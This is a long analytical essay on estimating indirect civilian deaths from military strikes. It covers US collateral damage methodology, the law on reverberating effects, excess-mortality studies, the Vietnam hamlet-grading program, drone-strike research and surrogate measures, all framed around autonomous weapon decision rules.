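The analyst mostly draws circles around the target. The radius combines the reach of the weapon's effects with its aiming error. In the first three levels of analysis, someone standing unprotected outside the circle has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. If the circle contains nothing civilian, the analyst normally rates the risk "low" and stops. Otherwise the analyst goes to the next level, where the choice of weapons is narrower and the circle is usually smaller.

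| Level | What the analyst considers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory |
| 2 | Precision-guided weapons only |
| 3 | A particular warhead and fuze |
| 4 | Usually a fuze that sets the warhead off underground or inside the target |
| 5 | An estimate of the number of casualties |

At level 5, the estimate for each building or open area is

$$C = \frac{A}{1000} \times \rho \times f,$$

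where $A$ is the affected area in square feet, $\rho$ is the number of people per 1,000 square feet, and $f$ is either 1 or 0.25. The lower value is for people indoors in the outer part of the circle.

Suppose the outer part of the circle covers a quarter of a three-storey apartment building that measures 100 by 50 feet. The affected floor area is 3,750 square feet. With 8 people per 1,000 square feet at night, $C = 3.75 \times 8 \times 0.25 = 7.5$, which the analyst rounds up to 8. With 2 people per 1,000 square feet by day, the estimate is 2. If the rules of engagement set a cutoff of 5, the analyst marks the strike "day attack only". If the estimate exceeds the cutoff at all times of day, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they have delegated it.

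The Joint Chiefs warn commanders not to treat these values as "ground truth". The method leaves out unpredictable passing cars and pedestrians, weapons that malfunction, and secondary explosions, such as when a bomb sets off an ammunition store. It isn't required for tank guns and most aircraft cannon. According to a footnote, most incidents of collateral damage come from misidentified targets. The casualty formula can't detect that error because the analyst assumes the identification is right.

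### Where later deaths drop out

If the target is a power station that serves both soldiers and civilians, the analyst counts the people inside it as civilian casualties unless intelligence shows otherwise. The formula has no term for people elsewhere who depend on the electricity.

Power lines show the gap most clearly. Lines that carry civilian electricity are on the list of things to avoid hitting, whatever their size. But if damage to a line is unavoidable and no other civilian object is nearby, the strike is still rated "low", presumably because power lines have no occupants. Analysts may also disregard structures that are clearly uninhabitable, such as the walls around a rooftop water cistern. The pump in the convoy case might appear on a no-strike list, since US intelligence keeps a database of protected water facilities. That would give planners a reason to avoid hitting it, but losing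 the pump would add no deaths from disease to $C$.

One important exception is a strike that could cause widespread, long-term or severe harm to civilians' health. Specialists estimate those casualties separately, and the analyst adds them to the total. The examples given are floods, uncontrollable fires, and releases of toxic or radioactive material. An analyst could perhaps read this step broadly enough to include damage to a city's waterworks, though in all the examples the strike releases something harmful, while a broken pump harms people by cutting off their water. Still, the total already includes some harm outside the blast, so if an army could estimate deaths from lost services, it could add them too.

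When time is short, aircrew or the soldiers directing them make a quicker "field" estimate, which the Joint Chiefs call a degraded mode with more risk. An autonomous weapon that chooses within seconds would have to rely on a similarly quick estimate, unless someone had already done the slower analysis for that place.

### The cuts to US civilian-harm work

Better estimates need records of what earlier strikes did. After press investigations of botched airstrikes in Afghanistan and Syria, the Pentagon adopted an action plan in 2022 that might have produced such records. According to Just Security, the plan set out more than 100 actions over four years, including creating a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and teams at the regional commands to assess harm and study the civilian surroundings of a target.

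In March 2025, Ismay and Khan's *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm* reported that staff had learned the center and the Pentagon's policy office for civilian harm would close. By June the Army had folded the center into its policy offices, according to Military.com's *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025). The Intercept reported in July 2026 that the center's staff had fallen from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. It also reported that the Pentagon had scrapped a database of civilian harm and was developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments.

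The Department of War Inspector General (2026) found that the department had made progress by February 2025 but had not fully implemented any of the plan's objectives by the end of that fiscal year. The report came out in May, on the day the commander of the US war in Iran said his forces had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. Another article in The Intercept (2026) pointed out that the database could have helped them do so. The center's former chief of harm assessments called the inspector general's report a "whitewash" because he thought it played down the damage.

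Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett (2026), in *From Promise to Peril*, argue that the reversal contributed to more civilian casualties. They cite a US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed more than 150 people, 120 of them children. The United States also began a new war in that period, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the reversal contributed. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) raised the possibility of a partial restoration in August. For now, the main consequence for estimating later deaths is a shorter observation window. If an army can't confirm that it bombed a school, it has little chance of tracing illnesses that appear a year after a strike on a pump.

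### Which later deaths the law counts

Lawyers call an attack's indirect harm its reverberating effects. Robinson and Nohle (2016), in *Proportionality and precautions in attack*, find growing agreement that commanders must consider reasonably foreseeable reverberating effects when they judge proportionality, but no consensus on how far that duty goes. They are legal advisers at the ICRC but wrote the article in a personal capacity.

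The ICRC's position, set out in *Principles and rules of international humanitarian law* (2020), is that indirect effects count insofar as they are reasonably foreseeable in the circumstances. It also sees "significant doubt" that armed forces take enough account of them. Commanders might therefore have judged some attacks disproportionate, rather than proportionate, if they had counted every effect they could foresee. An article on the ICRC's blog (2017) argues that armies have seen enough fighting in cities to know that wrecked infrastructure disrupts water and health care.

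The wording of the treaty supports this reading. Article 51(5)(b) sets no time limit and requires only the military advantage, not the harm, to be "concrete and direct". The diplomats who drafted the treaty in the 1970s also rejected proposals to count only harm close to the target. Robinson and Nohle add that in 2006 the members of the CCW agreed by consensus that the foreseeable effects of unexploded munitions, which can kill people years after a war, matter for proportionality.

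The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* takes a narrower view, generally limiting expected harm to immediate or direct harm that foreseeably results from the attack. It would still count hospital patients who die very soon after a strike on the power station that supplies the hospital, but not the economic harm to the family of a dead enemy soldier. The four deaths from the broken pump lie somewhere between those two examples. Just Security's *The Principle of Proportionality in the DoD Law of War Manual* proposes rewriting the passage to cover "direct or indirect harms reasonably foreseeable resulting from the attack".

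Others would narrow the duty by requiring a minimum probability. Christopher Greenwood, a British international lawyer, argued that a consequence is "expected" only if it is more likely than not. Robinson and Nohle reply that a 40% risk is still foreseeable and belongs in the judgement.

In the convoy case, if the chance $p$ that the strike breaks the pump is 0.3, the expected number of later deaths is $4p = 1.2$, but under Greenwood's test the commander ignores them. The commander still ignores them at $p = 0.49$ and presumably counts them all at $p = 0.51$, although the expected number rises only from 1.96 to 2.04. Near the cutoff, an error of two percentage points in $p$ would make a weapon using this test treat two almost identical strikes very differently, and nobody can estimate $p$ that precisely. For a machine, multiplying the number of deaths by their probability is clearly better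 than using a cutoff.

The best argument for counting fewer of these later deaths is that a commander has to be able to obey the rule. Whether people die after a power cut depends on how fast engineers repair the lines, whether aid agencies bring in water, and who gets the fuel for the generators. Robinson and Nohle accept that nobody can foresee every effect and that some are too remote to count. They also discuss tracing a later death back to the attack to test whether the attack was its "proximate cause", but they think this works better for judging an attack afterwards than for planning one. The argument that commanders must be able to obey the rule seems right for long chains of unlikely events, but it is much weaker for a pattern that armies have seen in one war after another, such as water failing when the electricity does.

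Opinions also differ on whose foresight matters. A subjective standard counts only what the commander actually expected, so an army that kept no records would be held responsible for less. Robinson and Nohle prefer a more objective standard, based on what a commander could have predicted. The subjective standard is even less attractive for a machine, which can predict only what its designers gave it the means to calculate.

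### Counting deaths after the event

Few people who die because of a war have that written on a death certificate. A woman whose kidneys fail because her dialysis clinic has no power looks, in the records, like any other kidney patient. Researchers therefore usually estimate excess deaths, which are the deaths above the number that would have occurred without the war:

$$E = (m_1 - m_0)\,N\,T.$$

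Here $m_1$ is the death rate during the war, $m_0$ is the baseline rate without it, $N$ is the population and $T$ is the length of the period. To estimate $m_1$ where official records have broken down, interviewers visit a random sample of households and ask who lived there before the war, who has been born since, and who has died, when and of what. These surveys miss households in which everyone died.

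Small samples give imprecise estimates. Les Roberts and colleagues surveyed 988 Iraqi households for *Mortality before and after the 2003 invasion of Iraq* (2004) and estimated 98,000 excess deaths, with a 95% confidence interval from 8,000 to 194,000.

The baseline can matter even more. It is the death rate there would have been without the war, which nobody can observe, so even a very large sample can't remove the doubt about it. The International Rescue Committee used surveys in the Democratic Republic of the Congo to estimate that there were 5.4 million excess deaths between 1998 and 2007, most of them from disease and malnutrition. It assumed a baseline of about 1.5 deaths per 1,000 people a month, roughly the average for sub-Saharan Africa. The Human Security Report Project, a Canadian research group, objected that Congo had been worse off than that before the war. It calculated that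 a baseline of 2.0 would reduce the estimate for the last six years of the period from 2.8 million to under 0.9 million.

Cross-country regression estimates the effect of war from the differences between years. In its simplest form,

$$m_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta W_{it} + \text{controls} + \text{error},$$

where $m_{it}$ is the death rate in country $i$ in year $t$, and $W_{it}$ is 1 in a year of war and 0 otherwise. The constant $\alpha_i$ absorbs whatever is always different about a country, so $\beta$ comes from comparing each country's war years with its own other years. Mohammed Jawad and colleagues, in *Estimating indirect mortality impacts of armed conflict in civilian populations* (2020), did this for 193 countries from 1990 to 2017, after removing battle deaths from the death rates. War went with 81.5 extra deaths per 100,000 people a year, with a 95% interval from 14.3 to 148.8. In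 a country of 20 million, that is about 16,000 deaths a year, but anything from 3,000 to 30,000 would fit the data.

Over the whole period, Jawad and colleagues attribute 29.4 million civilian deaths to war. About 21 million of these were from infectious disease, malnutrition and the conditions of pregnancy, birth and early infancy. However, a failing state can cause both war and disease, and the regression accounts for this only as far as its control variables capture state failure. The death rates are also partly estimates from statistical models, because countries at war tend to have the poorest records.

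### Multiplying the direct deaths

When there is no survey, some researchers estimate indirect deaths by multiplying the number of direct deaths by a ratio. The usual source for the ratio is the Geneva Declaration Secretariat's *Global Burden of Armed Violence* (2008). It found between 3 and 15 indirect deaths for each direct death in most of the recent conflicts with good data, and suggested 4 as a reasonable average.

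In *How Death Outlives War* (2023), Stephanie Savell of Brown University's Costs of War project applied that average to roughly 0.9 million direct deaths, of soldiers as well as civilians, in Afghanistan, Pakistan, Iraq, Syria and Yemen. This gave 3.6 to 3.8 million indirect deaths and a total of at least 4.5 million. Savell stresses that the true figure is unknown. The range reflects only the uncertainty about direct deaths. A ratio of 3 would give about 2.7 million indirect deaths, and a ratio of 15 would give about 13.5 million.

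Applying the same ratio to Gaza caused a dispute. In July 2024 Rasha Khatib, Martin McKee and Salim Yusuf published a letter in *The Lancet*, *Counting the dead in Gaza*. They added four indirect deaths for each of the 37,396 deaths reported by Gaza's health ministry, and wrote that up to 186,000 deaths could be attributable to the war. Many people repeated this as a count of those already dead, although it included deaths in the months and years to come. Michael Spagat, an economist who studies war deaths, called the projection implausible, partly because wars differ too much for a ratio from one to apply to another.

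The count of direct deaths was itself uncertain. In *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip*, Zeina Jamaluddine and colleagues (2025) compared three overlapping lists of the dead: hospital records, an online survey and obituaries on social media. If independent lists share few names, many deaths are probably missing from all of them. They estimated 64,260 deaths from injuries by the end of June 2024, with an interval from about 55,300 to 78,500, and concluded that the health ministry had missed about 41% of these deaths. Estimating indirect deaths as a multiple of direct deaths also multiplies any error in the direct count.

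Spagat and colleagues then carried out a household survey, reported in *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (2026). Around the start of January 2025, interviewers asked 2,000 households about some 9,700 people. They couldn't enter parts of the north or Rafah, so they interviewed people displaced from there. The researchers estimated that 75,200 people had died violently since October 2023 (interval 63,600 to 86,800). They also estimated about 16,300 non-violent deaths, some 8,500 more than they would have expected without the war (interval for the excess about 4,500 to 12,500).

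That is about 0.11 excess non-violent deaths for each violent one, far below 4. This is good evidence against treating 186,000 as the number already dead by mid-2024. It doesn't show how many people will eventually die, because the survey ended in January 2025, seven months before the United Nations-backed hunger monitoring system confirmed famine in part of Gaza. People whose cancer went untreated in 2024 may also die years later. This makes a ratio with no end date hard to test.

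### From a whole war to one strike

Having a weapon multiply its own casualty estimate by 4 would be easy but would give perverse results. In the convoy case, the strike kills 1 person directly, so the rule would give 4 later deaths, which happens to be right. But it would also give 4 if the convoy were miles from any pump. For an attack on an unstaffed power station at night, it would give 0 later deaths because nobody would die directly, even if the station supplied every hospital in the city.

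An average per strike is not much better. Suppose a town has four pumping stations and can manage with two. Losing the first or second kills nobody, losing the third leads to 300 deaths, and losing the fourth leads to 500 more. The average is 200 deaths per strike, although no single strike adds 200. What the weapon needs is the marginal effect, which is the difference between the deaths with this strike and without it, given what is already broken. (Some researchers have tried to measure the effects of particular bombing campaigns and drone strikes, which comes closer.)

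A better estimate would start from the services that a strike might interrupt:

$$\text{expected later deaths} = \sum_j p_j\,N_j\,\Delta m_j\,T_j.$$

For each service $j$, $p_j$ is the chance that the strike makes it fail, $N_j$ is the number of people who lose it, $\Delta m_j$ is the rise in their monthly death rate, and $T_j$ is the number of months until it works again. If a strike has a 50% chance of stopping a station that serves 50,000 people for six months, and each month without it adds 1 death per 10,000 people, the expected number of deaths is $0.5 \times 50{,}000 \times 0.0001 \times 6 = 15$. Engineers could supply $N_j$ and perhaps $p_j$, and surveys from other wars might provide an estimate of $\Delta m_j$. But $T_j$ depends partly on whether anyone bombs the repair crew. If all four numbers were too low by a factor of two, the estimated number of deaths would be too low by a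 factor of 16.

Checking the forecast afterwards is harder still. Suppose the station does fail and 30 people die over the six months. A survey that covered 10,000 of the 50,000 residents, about as many people as the Gaza survey, would find 6 of those deaths on average. At an ordinary death rate of 5 per 1,000 a year, it would also find about 25 deaths unrelated to the station, and that number would commonly vary by 5 in either direction by chance. The researchers could not tell whether the strike had killed anyone, so even a careful survey would barely help the weapon's designers correct $\Delta m_j$.

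## What do past wars show about the later effects of targeting rules?

A survey after a single strike can rarely show whether it caused deaths months later. Studies of thousands of strikes can do better, but only if the places hit were chosen almost at random. Armies bomb places where they already expect trouble, so trouble after a strike might have happened without it. Economists have found strikes in Vietnam and Pakistan that come close enough to random to study. Most of their studies measure violence, government or income rather than lives saved, so they test targeting rules against goals that are only close to minimizing deaths.

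### How a computer graded hamlets in Vietnam

During the Vietnam War, the United States ran a program on mainframe computers that is the nearest historical parallel to a weapon with a local decision rule. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, reconstructed the program and used a quirk in it to estimate the effects of bombing.

In 1967 the United States and South Vietnam began grading the security of hamlets, the small settlements that make up a village. At first American advisers chose a letter from A to E by judgement. Two studies in 1968 found that these grades often didn't match conditions on the ground, so the United States hired a consulting firm to replace them with a formula. Advisers now answered 169 questions about security, politics and the economy in each hamlet. The program sorted most of the questions into 19 groups and did the following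 for each group:

1. Treat all five grades, from A (very secure) to E (very insecure), as equally likely.
2. Update those probabilities with the answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$. A table gives the chance of each answer in a hamlet of each grade, and Bayes's rule turns these chances into the probability of grade $g$:

$$P(g \mid a_1,\dots,a_m) = \frac{\prod_i P(a_i \mid g)}{\sum_{h}\prod_i P(a_i \mid h)}.$$

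3. Count A as 5 points, B as 4, and so on down to 1 for E, and compute the expected score:

$$s = 5P(A) + 4P(B) + 3P(C) + 2P(D) + P(E).$$

4. Round $s$ to the nearest whole number.

The program then combined the 19 rounded numbers, two or three at a time, until one grade remained for the hamlet.

Suppose the answers in one group give a 49% chance of an A and a 51% chance of a B. Then $s = 4.49$, which rounds down to a B. If the chances are reversed, $s = 4.51$, which rounds up to an A. The program combined two numbers by averaging them and rounding down, so an A and a B produced a B. A tiny difference in the answers could therefore change the final grade.

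The tables in step 2 were fairly arbitrary. For at least one group of questions, the designers asked officers in the field to estimate the chances. The estimates varied widely, so the designers dropped the most extreme ones and averaged the rest.

After a trial in 1969, Air Force planners could use the final letter grade when they allocated bombing missions. People still chose the targets, and they also considered troop positions and enemy movements. But more than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam were not responses to real-time intelligence, so the grade could influence which targets they chose.

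### Comparing hamlets on either side of a threshold

Planners never saw the unrounded scores, because the computer neither printed nor saved them. A hamlet that barely earned an A looked safer to planners than one that barely missed it, although the two were almost identical. Dell and Querubin recomputed the unrounded scores and compared hamlets just below a threshold with those just above it.

Hamlets that barely earned an A had about a 5% chance of being hit in a given month, compared with about 10% for those that barely missed it. The chance jumped from about 55% just above the threshold between D and E to nearly 75% just below it, but there was no jump between C and D. Averaged over all the thresholds, falling just below one raised the share of months with air or artillery strikes near homes in the next quarter by 5.4 percentage points, compared with an overall average of 28%.

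The comparison works only if nothing else changed at the threshold. Dell and Querubin found that hamlets on either side of it had been bombed equally often before the grading and had similar levels of insurgent activity, schooling and trade. Grades from the pilot, which planners did not receive, had no effect on later bombing. The grade also did not affect where ground troops operated in the following quarter.

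To turn the comparison into an effect of bombing, they divided one jump by another:

$$\text{effect of bombing} = \frac{\text{jump in the outcome at the threshold}}{\text{jump in bombing at the threshold}}.$$

Over the rest of the American war, the share of months in which a hamlet was hit was 4.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a threshold than for hamlets just above it. The estimates imply that hamlets just below were about 2.8 points less likely to count as highly secure. Dividing the two gives $-2.8/4.4 \approx -0.64$, the change in that probability for a hamlet hit every month compared with one never hit. The average hamlet was hit in 26% of months, so average bombing lowered its chance of high security by $0.64 \times 26 \approx 17$ points.

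### What the bombing did

The bombing strengthened the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents it was supposed to weaken, and it weakened the local government. The table gives the estimated effect of average bombing compared with no bombing, in percentage points. The 95% ranges are calculated from the standard errors in the paper.

| Outcome during the war | Average | Effect of bombing | Approximate 95% range |
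|---|---|---|---|
| Village has an active Viet Cong guerrilla squad | 38% | +27 | +5 to +49 |
| Viet Cong political branch is active | 25% | +25 | +6 to +45 |
| Viet Cong attack the hamlet in a given month | 16% | +9 | −1 to +18 |
| Village government collects taxes | 70% | −25 | −47 to −2 |
| All posts on the village committee are filled | 84% | −21 | −40 to −1 |
| Children have access to a primary school | 88% | −16 | −32 to −1 |
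| Households take part in non-communist civic groups | 29% | −13 | −27 to 0 |

The directions of the effects are more trustworthy than their sizes. The ranges are wide, and the calculation extrapolates from a 4.4-point difference in bombing to a 26-point difference, assuming that the effect grows in proportion.

The guerrilla squads matter most for interpreting these results because their members came from the village itself, so fighters arriving from elsewhere would not have made the squads grow. Dell and Querubin also found little effect on neighbouring villages, and that effect was mostly in the same direction as in the bombed village. Bombing a village therefore doesn't seem to have frightened its neighbours into cooperating, which some American strategists had hoped it would do.

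The most likely explanation is that the bombs hit civilians and led survivors to join the fight. Half the bombs from a common type of aircraft landed more than 447 feet from the target, and many Viet Cong were part-time fighters who looked like other villagers. One North Vietnamese soldier recalled going south to fight because an American bomb had killed the person he was engaged to. Poverty may also have contributed, although the economic effects were weaker and came later.

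American advisers supplied much of the data and could have slanted their answers to make the bombing look useful or necessary. But public opinion surveys and military records showed a similar pattern. South Vietnamese officials also kept collecting the answers for a year after the Americans left, and the estimated effect on security did not clearly change.

### A rule that called for more bombing

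The program created a feedback loop in which bombing made a hamlet less secure, the next quarter's answers lowered its score, and the lower score made more bombing likely. An automated planner that treated each grade only as a measure of how much bombing a hamlet needed would have made the same error every quarter, even with perfectly accurate answers. Winfield's robot also took no account of its earlier choices, but its dithering ended once it was too late to rescue anyone. In Vietnam, the error could continue because the lower scores made further bombing seem justified.

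In the quarter after the grading, average bombing had already worsened security by about 19 points. Killing guerrillas reduces their number that day, so if the strikes brought any such gain, later recruitment had outweighed it within about three months. Harm to local government took longer to appear. The overall quality of local government showed no clear change in the next quarter, but over the rest of the war average bombing lowered the chance of a well-run administration by 8 points. Officials who watched for only three months could have caught the damage to security but would have missed most of the damage to government.

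They would also have needed the right measure. The Air Force liked to count missions flown and tons of bombs dropped, and the Army counted enemy dead. Recorded Viet Cong deaths near heavily bombed hamlets rose over the course of the war. An officer who trusted these counts, which were unreliable and included civilians, would have seen success in places where the insurgency was growing.

A second comparison suggests that a different rule might have done better. In the north of South Vietnam, the US Marines limited their firepower, placed small units in villages and built schools and clinics. Across a boundary to the south, the Army relied on raids and artillery. In districts it took over from the Marines in 1967, the Army used 88% of its shells for harassing fire at general areas rather than specific targets. Hamlets just on the Marines' side of the boundary suffered fewer Viet Cong attacks,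 and people in the Marines' region were 16 points more likely to report liking Americans. The Viet Cong's political activity showed no clear difference. Dell and Querubin can't rule out that other differences between the two services, such as how they rotated officers, explain part of these results.

These results apply only to strikes that planners ordered on thin intelligence and would not have ordered if the hamlet's grade had been different. They don't cover strikes on known important targets, which planners would have ordered whatever the grade. An accurate weapon that killed only fighters might also provoke fewer people. And in some wars heavy fire seems to have worked. Dell and Querubin cite a study of Chechnya by the political scientist Jason Lyall, who argued that Russian shelling was close to random because soldiers, who were often drunk, fired at random intervals. The shelled villages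 then had substantially fewer insurgent attacks.

### Drone strikes in Pakistan

American drones in Pakistan were much more accurate than the bombers in Vietnam, so they offer some evidence on whether precision solves the problem, but researchers disagree about the answer.

Johnston and Sarbahi (2016), in *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan*, found that strikes from 2007 to 2011 were associated with fewer and less deadly militant attacks, and with fewer attacks on tribal elders. They read this as some support for the view that strikes disrupt militant groups. But they could not tell from their data whether strikes increased recruitment, and their findings did not suggest long-term effects in either direction.

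Their evidence is a correlation, and the timing of strikes could explain it. If the United States struck most often at the height of a militant offensive, violence would tend to fall afterwards even if the strikes had no effect on it.

*Gone with the wind* (Mahmood and Jetter, 2023) uses the wind, which nobody controls, to estimate how US drone strikes affected terrorism in Pakistan. Strong winds hamper drones. According to *Killing to Multiply*, MHRC's plain-language summary of the research, the United States carried out fewer strikes on days when the wind was strong at Miran Shah, a town in the tribal region where the strikes were concentrated. If terrorism across Pakistan is higher in the weeks after calm days than after windy ones, and wind affects terrorism only through drones, then the extra strikes on calm days caused the difference.

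Mahmood and Jetter concluded that the 420 drone strikes in Pakistan between 2006 and 2016 encouraged terrorism over the following days and weeks. They attribute up to 19% of all terrorist attacks in the country in that period, and more than 3,000 deaths in those attacks, to the strikes. They also found more anger in a leading Pakistani newspaper's articles about drones. In *Comment on "Gone with the Wind"*, other researchers reproduced all of Mahmood and Jetter's results and found the main ones robust in four further analyses.

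Reproducing the results cannot prove the assumption about wind. Militants also travel and plant bombs outdoors, so bad weather might directly reduce their attacks. This problem matters less for attacks far from Miran Shah, where the weather may differ.

The upper estimate works out to about 7 terrorism deaths per drone strike. Those people could have died weeks later in another part of the country, so a calculation based on the missile's blast radius would leave them out. An aircraft that compared deaths from firing with deaths from waiting could be wrong about which would be greater, even if its missile hit only the man it was aimed at.

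The political scientist Anouk Rigterink also relied on chance, comparing what militant groups did after a drone strike killed the leader it targeted with what they did after a strike missed. According to Political Science Now's *Drone strikes targeting terrorist leaders could increase terrorism*, she collected accounts of about 379 strikes between 2004 and 2015, of which 137 targeted an individual leader, and argued that whether a strike hit or missed was essentially random. Groups carried out more attacks after a hit than after a miss. The increase was statistically significant in three of the following six months, ranging from about 48% to 70% in those months. Rigterink's best explanation is that new leaders struggled to control their men.

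The studies differ in what they compare as well as in what they find:

| Study | Period | Comparison | Violence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston and Sarbahi | 2007–2011 | More strikes with fewer strikes | Lower |
| Mahmood and Jetter | 2006–2016 | Calm days with windy days | Higher over days and weeks |
| Rigterink | 2004–2015 | Leader killed with leader missed | Higher in some of the next six months |

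Studies also disagree because some examine single strikes and others examine whole campaigns. *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence* (Mir and Moore, 2019) found that insurgent violence fell during the American drone campaign by more than the damage from the strikes could explain. Mir and Moore attribute much of the fall to fear, since militants who expected a strike moved and communicated less and stopped trusting one another.

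Comparing windy days with calm ones would largely miss this effect, because militants live under the threat of drones on both. Rigterink's comparison would miss it too, because a missile struck whether or not it killed the leader. So a drone campaign might reduce violence overall while each additional strike increases it. If so, a weapon could not determine whether the campaign was worthwhile by evaluating its strikes one at a time, and a commander would need more than the campaign's overall result to decide which strikes to leave out.

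The evidence on recruitment is also mixed. According to a review by Butt (2019), the political scientist Aqil Shah interviewed people in Pakistan and found no evidence that drone strikes significantly affected militant recruitment. Shah's finding doesn't contradict Rigterink's, because a group can carry out more attacks without new members. The finding is harder to reconcile with the idea that public anger drives the violence Mahmood and Jetter found.

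### Decades after the bombs

The effects of bombing on income can last for decades or disappear, and economists have found both among neighbouring countries in the same conflict. In theory, a region should catch up if bombs destroy only buildings and machines, because investment should return. But the region may stay poor if the bombing leaves people too poor to save, which economists call a poverty trap.

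Miguel and Roland (2011), in *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, compared 584 Vietnamese districts. About 70% of the bombs and other munitions fell on 10% of the districts, many near the 17th parallel, the border between North and South Vietnam. American and Soviet negotiators had put the border there in 1954 instead of somewhat further north or south. Miguel and Roland therefore treated a district's distance from the border as causing nearly random variation in how heavily the United States bombed it.

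They found no lasting effect on local poverty. Compared with no bombing, average bombing raised the 1999 poverty rate by an estimated 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% range from a 1.9-point fall to a 3.5-point rise. The national rate was 41%. Heavily bombed provinces seem to have been somewhat poorer in 1992–93, although that difference could be due to chance. Their consumption then grew faster, probably helped by the government's greater investment in heavily bombed regions in the early 1980s.

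Twelve years later, *Corrigendum to "The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam"* (Miguel and Roland, 2023) corrected an error that other researchers had found. Miguel and Roland had converted the map coordinates of districts and provinces incorrectly. Fixing the error changed the estimates modestly and the main findings hardly at all.

The result was different in Laos. *Collateral Damage* (Riaño and Valencia Caicedo, 2024) used bombing records and satellite images to show that heavily bombed regions were still less developed almost fifty years after the secret American air war of 1964 to 1973. An increase in bombing of one standard deviation, a common statistical measure of how much regions differ, was associated with 7.1% lower GDP per person. An earlier summary, *Apocalypse Laos* (Riaño and Valencia, 2021), presents the research as a test of the idea that countries stay poor partly because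 of conflict.

Extra investment by the Vietnamese government is one possible reason Vietnam recovered when Laos did not. Unexploded bombs are another, since they keep farmers off their land and are expensive to clear, but Miguel and Roland lacked the data to study them fully in Vietnam. The two studies also measure different things at different times. Nobody planning a strike in 1968 could have predicted from the bomb's weight and target whether the local economy would recover.

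The bombing may also have done lasting harm even though Miguel and Roland found no lasting poverty. They compared districts, so they could not measure any loss that all of Vietnam shared. A poverty rate also covers only people who are still alive. If a bomb kills half a village and the survivors recover, the village's poverty rate may look normal 25 years later. This is a serious problem with using income to check an objective of preserving life.

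Even decades later, researchers can still disagree about whether an effect exists. In 2021 the political scientist Joan Barceló linked wartime violence in Vietnam to more civic engagement decades later, which would reverse the wartime decline in the South. Edmund Malesky and a co-author replied that the difference arose because the Communist Party had been stronger in the affected areas before the war. Barceló (2024), in *Omitted variable bias and wartime legacies*, answered that they had left out essential geographical variables. The journal then found that one claim in his answer rested on two coding mistakes, although JCRE's *Erratum* (2024) adds that these do not undermine all his claims. If Malesky is right, areas near the 17th parallel already differed politically before they were bombed, so distance from it is a poor substitute for random assignment.

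### Why a weapon could not find this out for itself

Even if an autonomous weapon recorded every strike, its data would lack the accidental variation in targeting that made these studies possible. It fires when its rule favours firing, so the places it strikes differ from the places it spares on the factors the rule considers. If violence rises after its strikes, the records alone can't show whether the strikes caused the rise or the rule correctly predicted it. In Vietnam, a simple comparison of more and less heavily bombed hamlets happens to give results similar to those at the thresholds, but Dell and Querubin needed the thresholds to establish that.

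Designers could deliberately create the kind of random variation that rounding produced by accident. When the expected deaths from firing and waiting were nearly equal, the weapon could choose between them at random. This would add few expected deaths, and each case would be more informative than one in which a rounded grade only slightly influenced the planners. But someone would still have to spend months or years of a war tracking what happened in the places the weapon fired on and the places it spared, and the weapon would keep using its old rule until they finished.

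Dell and Querubin reached their answer more than forty years after the bombing, and they almost didn't have the records to do it. The electronic records probably survived only because lawyers subpoenaed the computer tapes for a lawsuit involving IBM. The tables needed to recompute the scores were in uncatalogued papers at an Army post in Washington.

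## When does an early measurement stand in reliably for lives saved?

Designers who want to correct an autonomous weapon during a war can't wait decades for economists to work out what its strikes did. They need something they can measure within days or weeks, such as the number of people who died on the first day or whether fighting in a district has stopped. Statisticians use the term "surrogate" for an early measure that replaces a later, more important outcome. A surrogate for lives saved is reliable only if the actions that improve it also save lives. Even in medicine, where researchers can run controlled experiments, some surrogates have failed badly.

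Technology companies also have to judge changes before they know the long-run results. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes their simplest method, the "autosurrogate". They measure the short-run effect on some metric, often after seven days, and use it as the long-run effect, sometimes after multiplying it by a conversion factor. Multiplying first-day deaths by 4 to estimate later deaths would be an example.

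### Prentice's condition

The strictest well-known test for a surrogate comes from the biostatistician Ross Prentice. Let $W$ be 1 if a patient receives a treatment and 0 if not, $S$ the early measure and $Y$ the later outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, required in essence that

$$P(Y \mid S, W=1) = P(Y \mid S, W=0).$$

In other words, once we know $S$, finding out which treatment the patient had tells us nothing more about $Y$. The early measure must also help to predict the outcome. (Prentice stated the condition for the death rate at each moment, given everything $S$ had shown up to then.)

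First-day deaths fail this test in the convoy case. If the aircraft strikes and breaks the pump, 1 person dies on the first day and 5 have died after thirteen months. If 1 person dies on the first day in a place where nobody broke a pump, the total after thirteen months is still 1. The first-day count is the same in both cases, but the later total depends on whether there was a strike. Prentice discusses a close medical parallel, in which a trial counts deaths in the first two years in place of all deaths. That works only if the treatments make no difference to death rates after those two years.

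A surrogate is also valid only for the particular treatments being compared. Prentice thought blood pressure readings might serve to compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but not drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, quiet in a district might be a fair way to compare two kinds of foot patrol, but a bad way to compare patrols with air strikes, which, unlike patrols, can damage water pipes.

Choosing a better measure is hard. Prentice considered using diagnoses of advanced breast cancer in place of deaths to evaluate screening programs. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that cancers outside it rarely kill, but narrow enough that those inside it are equally deadly in screened and unscreened women. A measure such as "the water supply has failed" has the same problem. It must include every failure that can kill people, and failures caused by a strike must be as deadly as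 those caused by ordinary wear. Failures after a strike are probably deadlier, because repair crews take longer to reach a pump when they fear a second strike.

A strong correlation between the early measure and the outcome does not make the measure a reliable substitute. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) examines the case where the two are perfectly correlated within each group of a randomised trial. Suppose a district with $q$ quiet days a month has $40 - q$ deaths a year without strikes and $50 - q$ with them, because strikes also damage clinics. In both groups, each extra quiet day goes with exactly one fewer death. If strikes raise the average from 10 quiet days to 15, deaths still rise from 30 to 35.

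### The heart drugs

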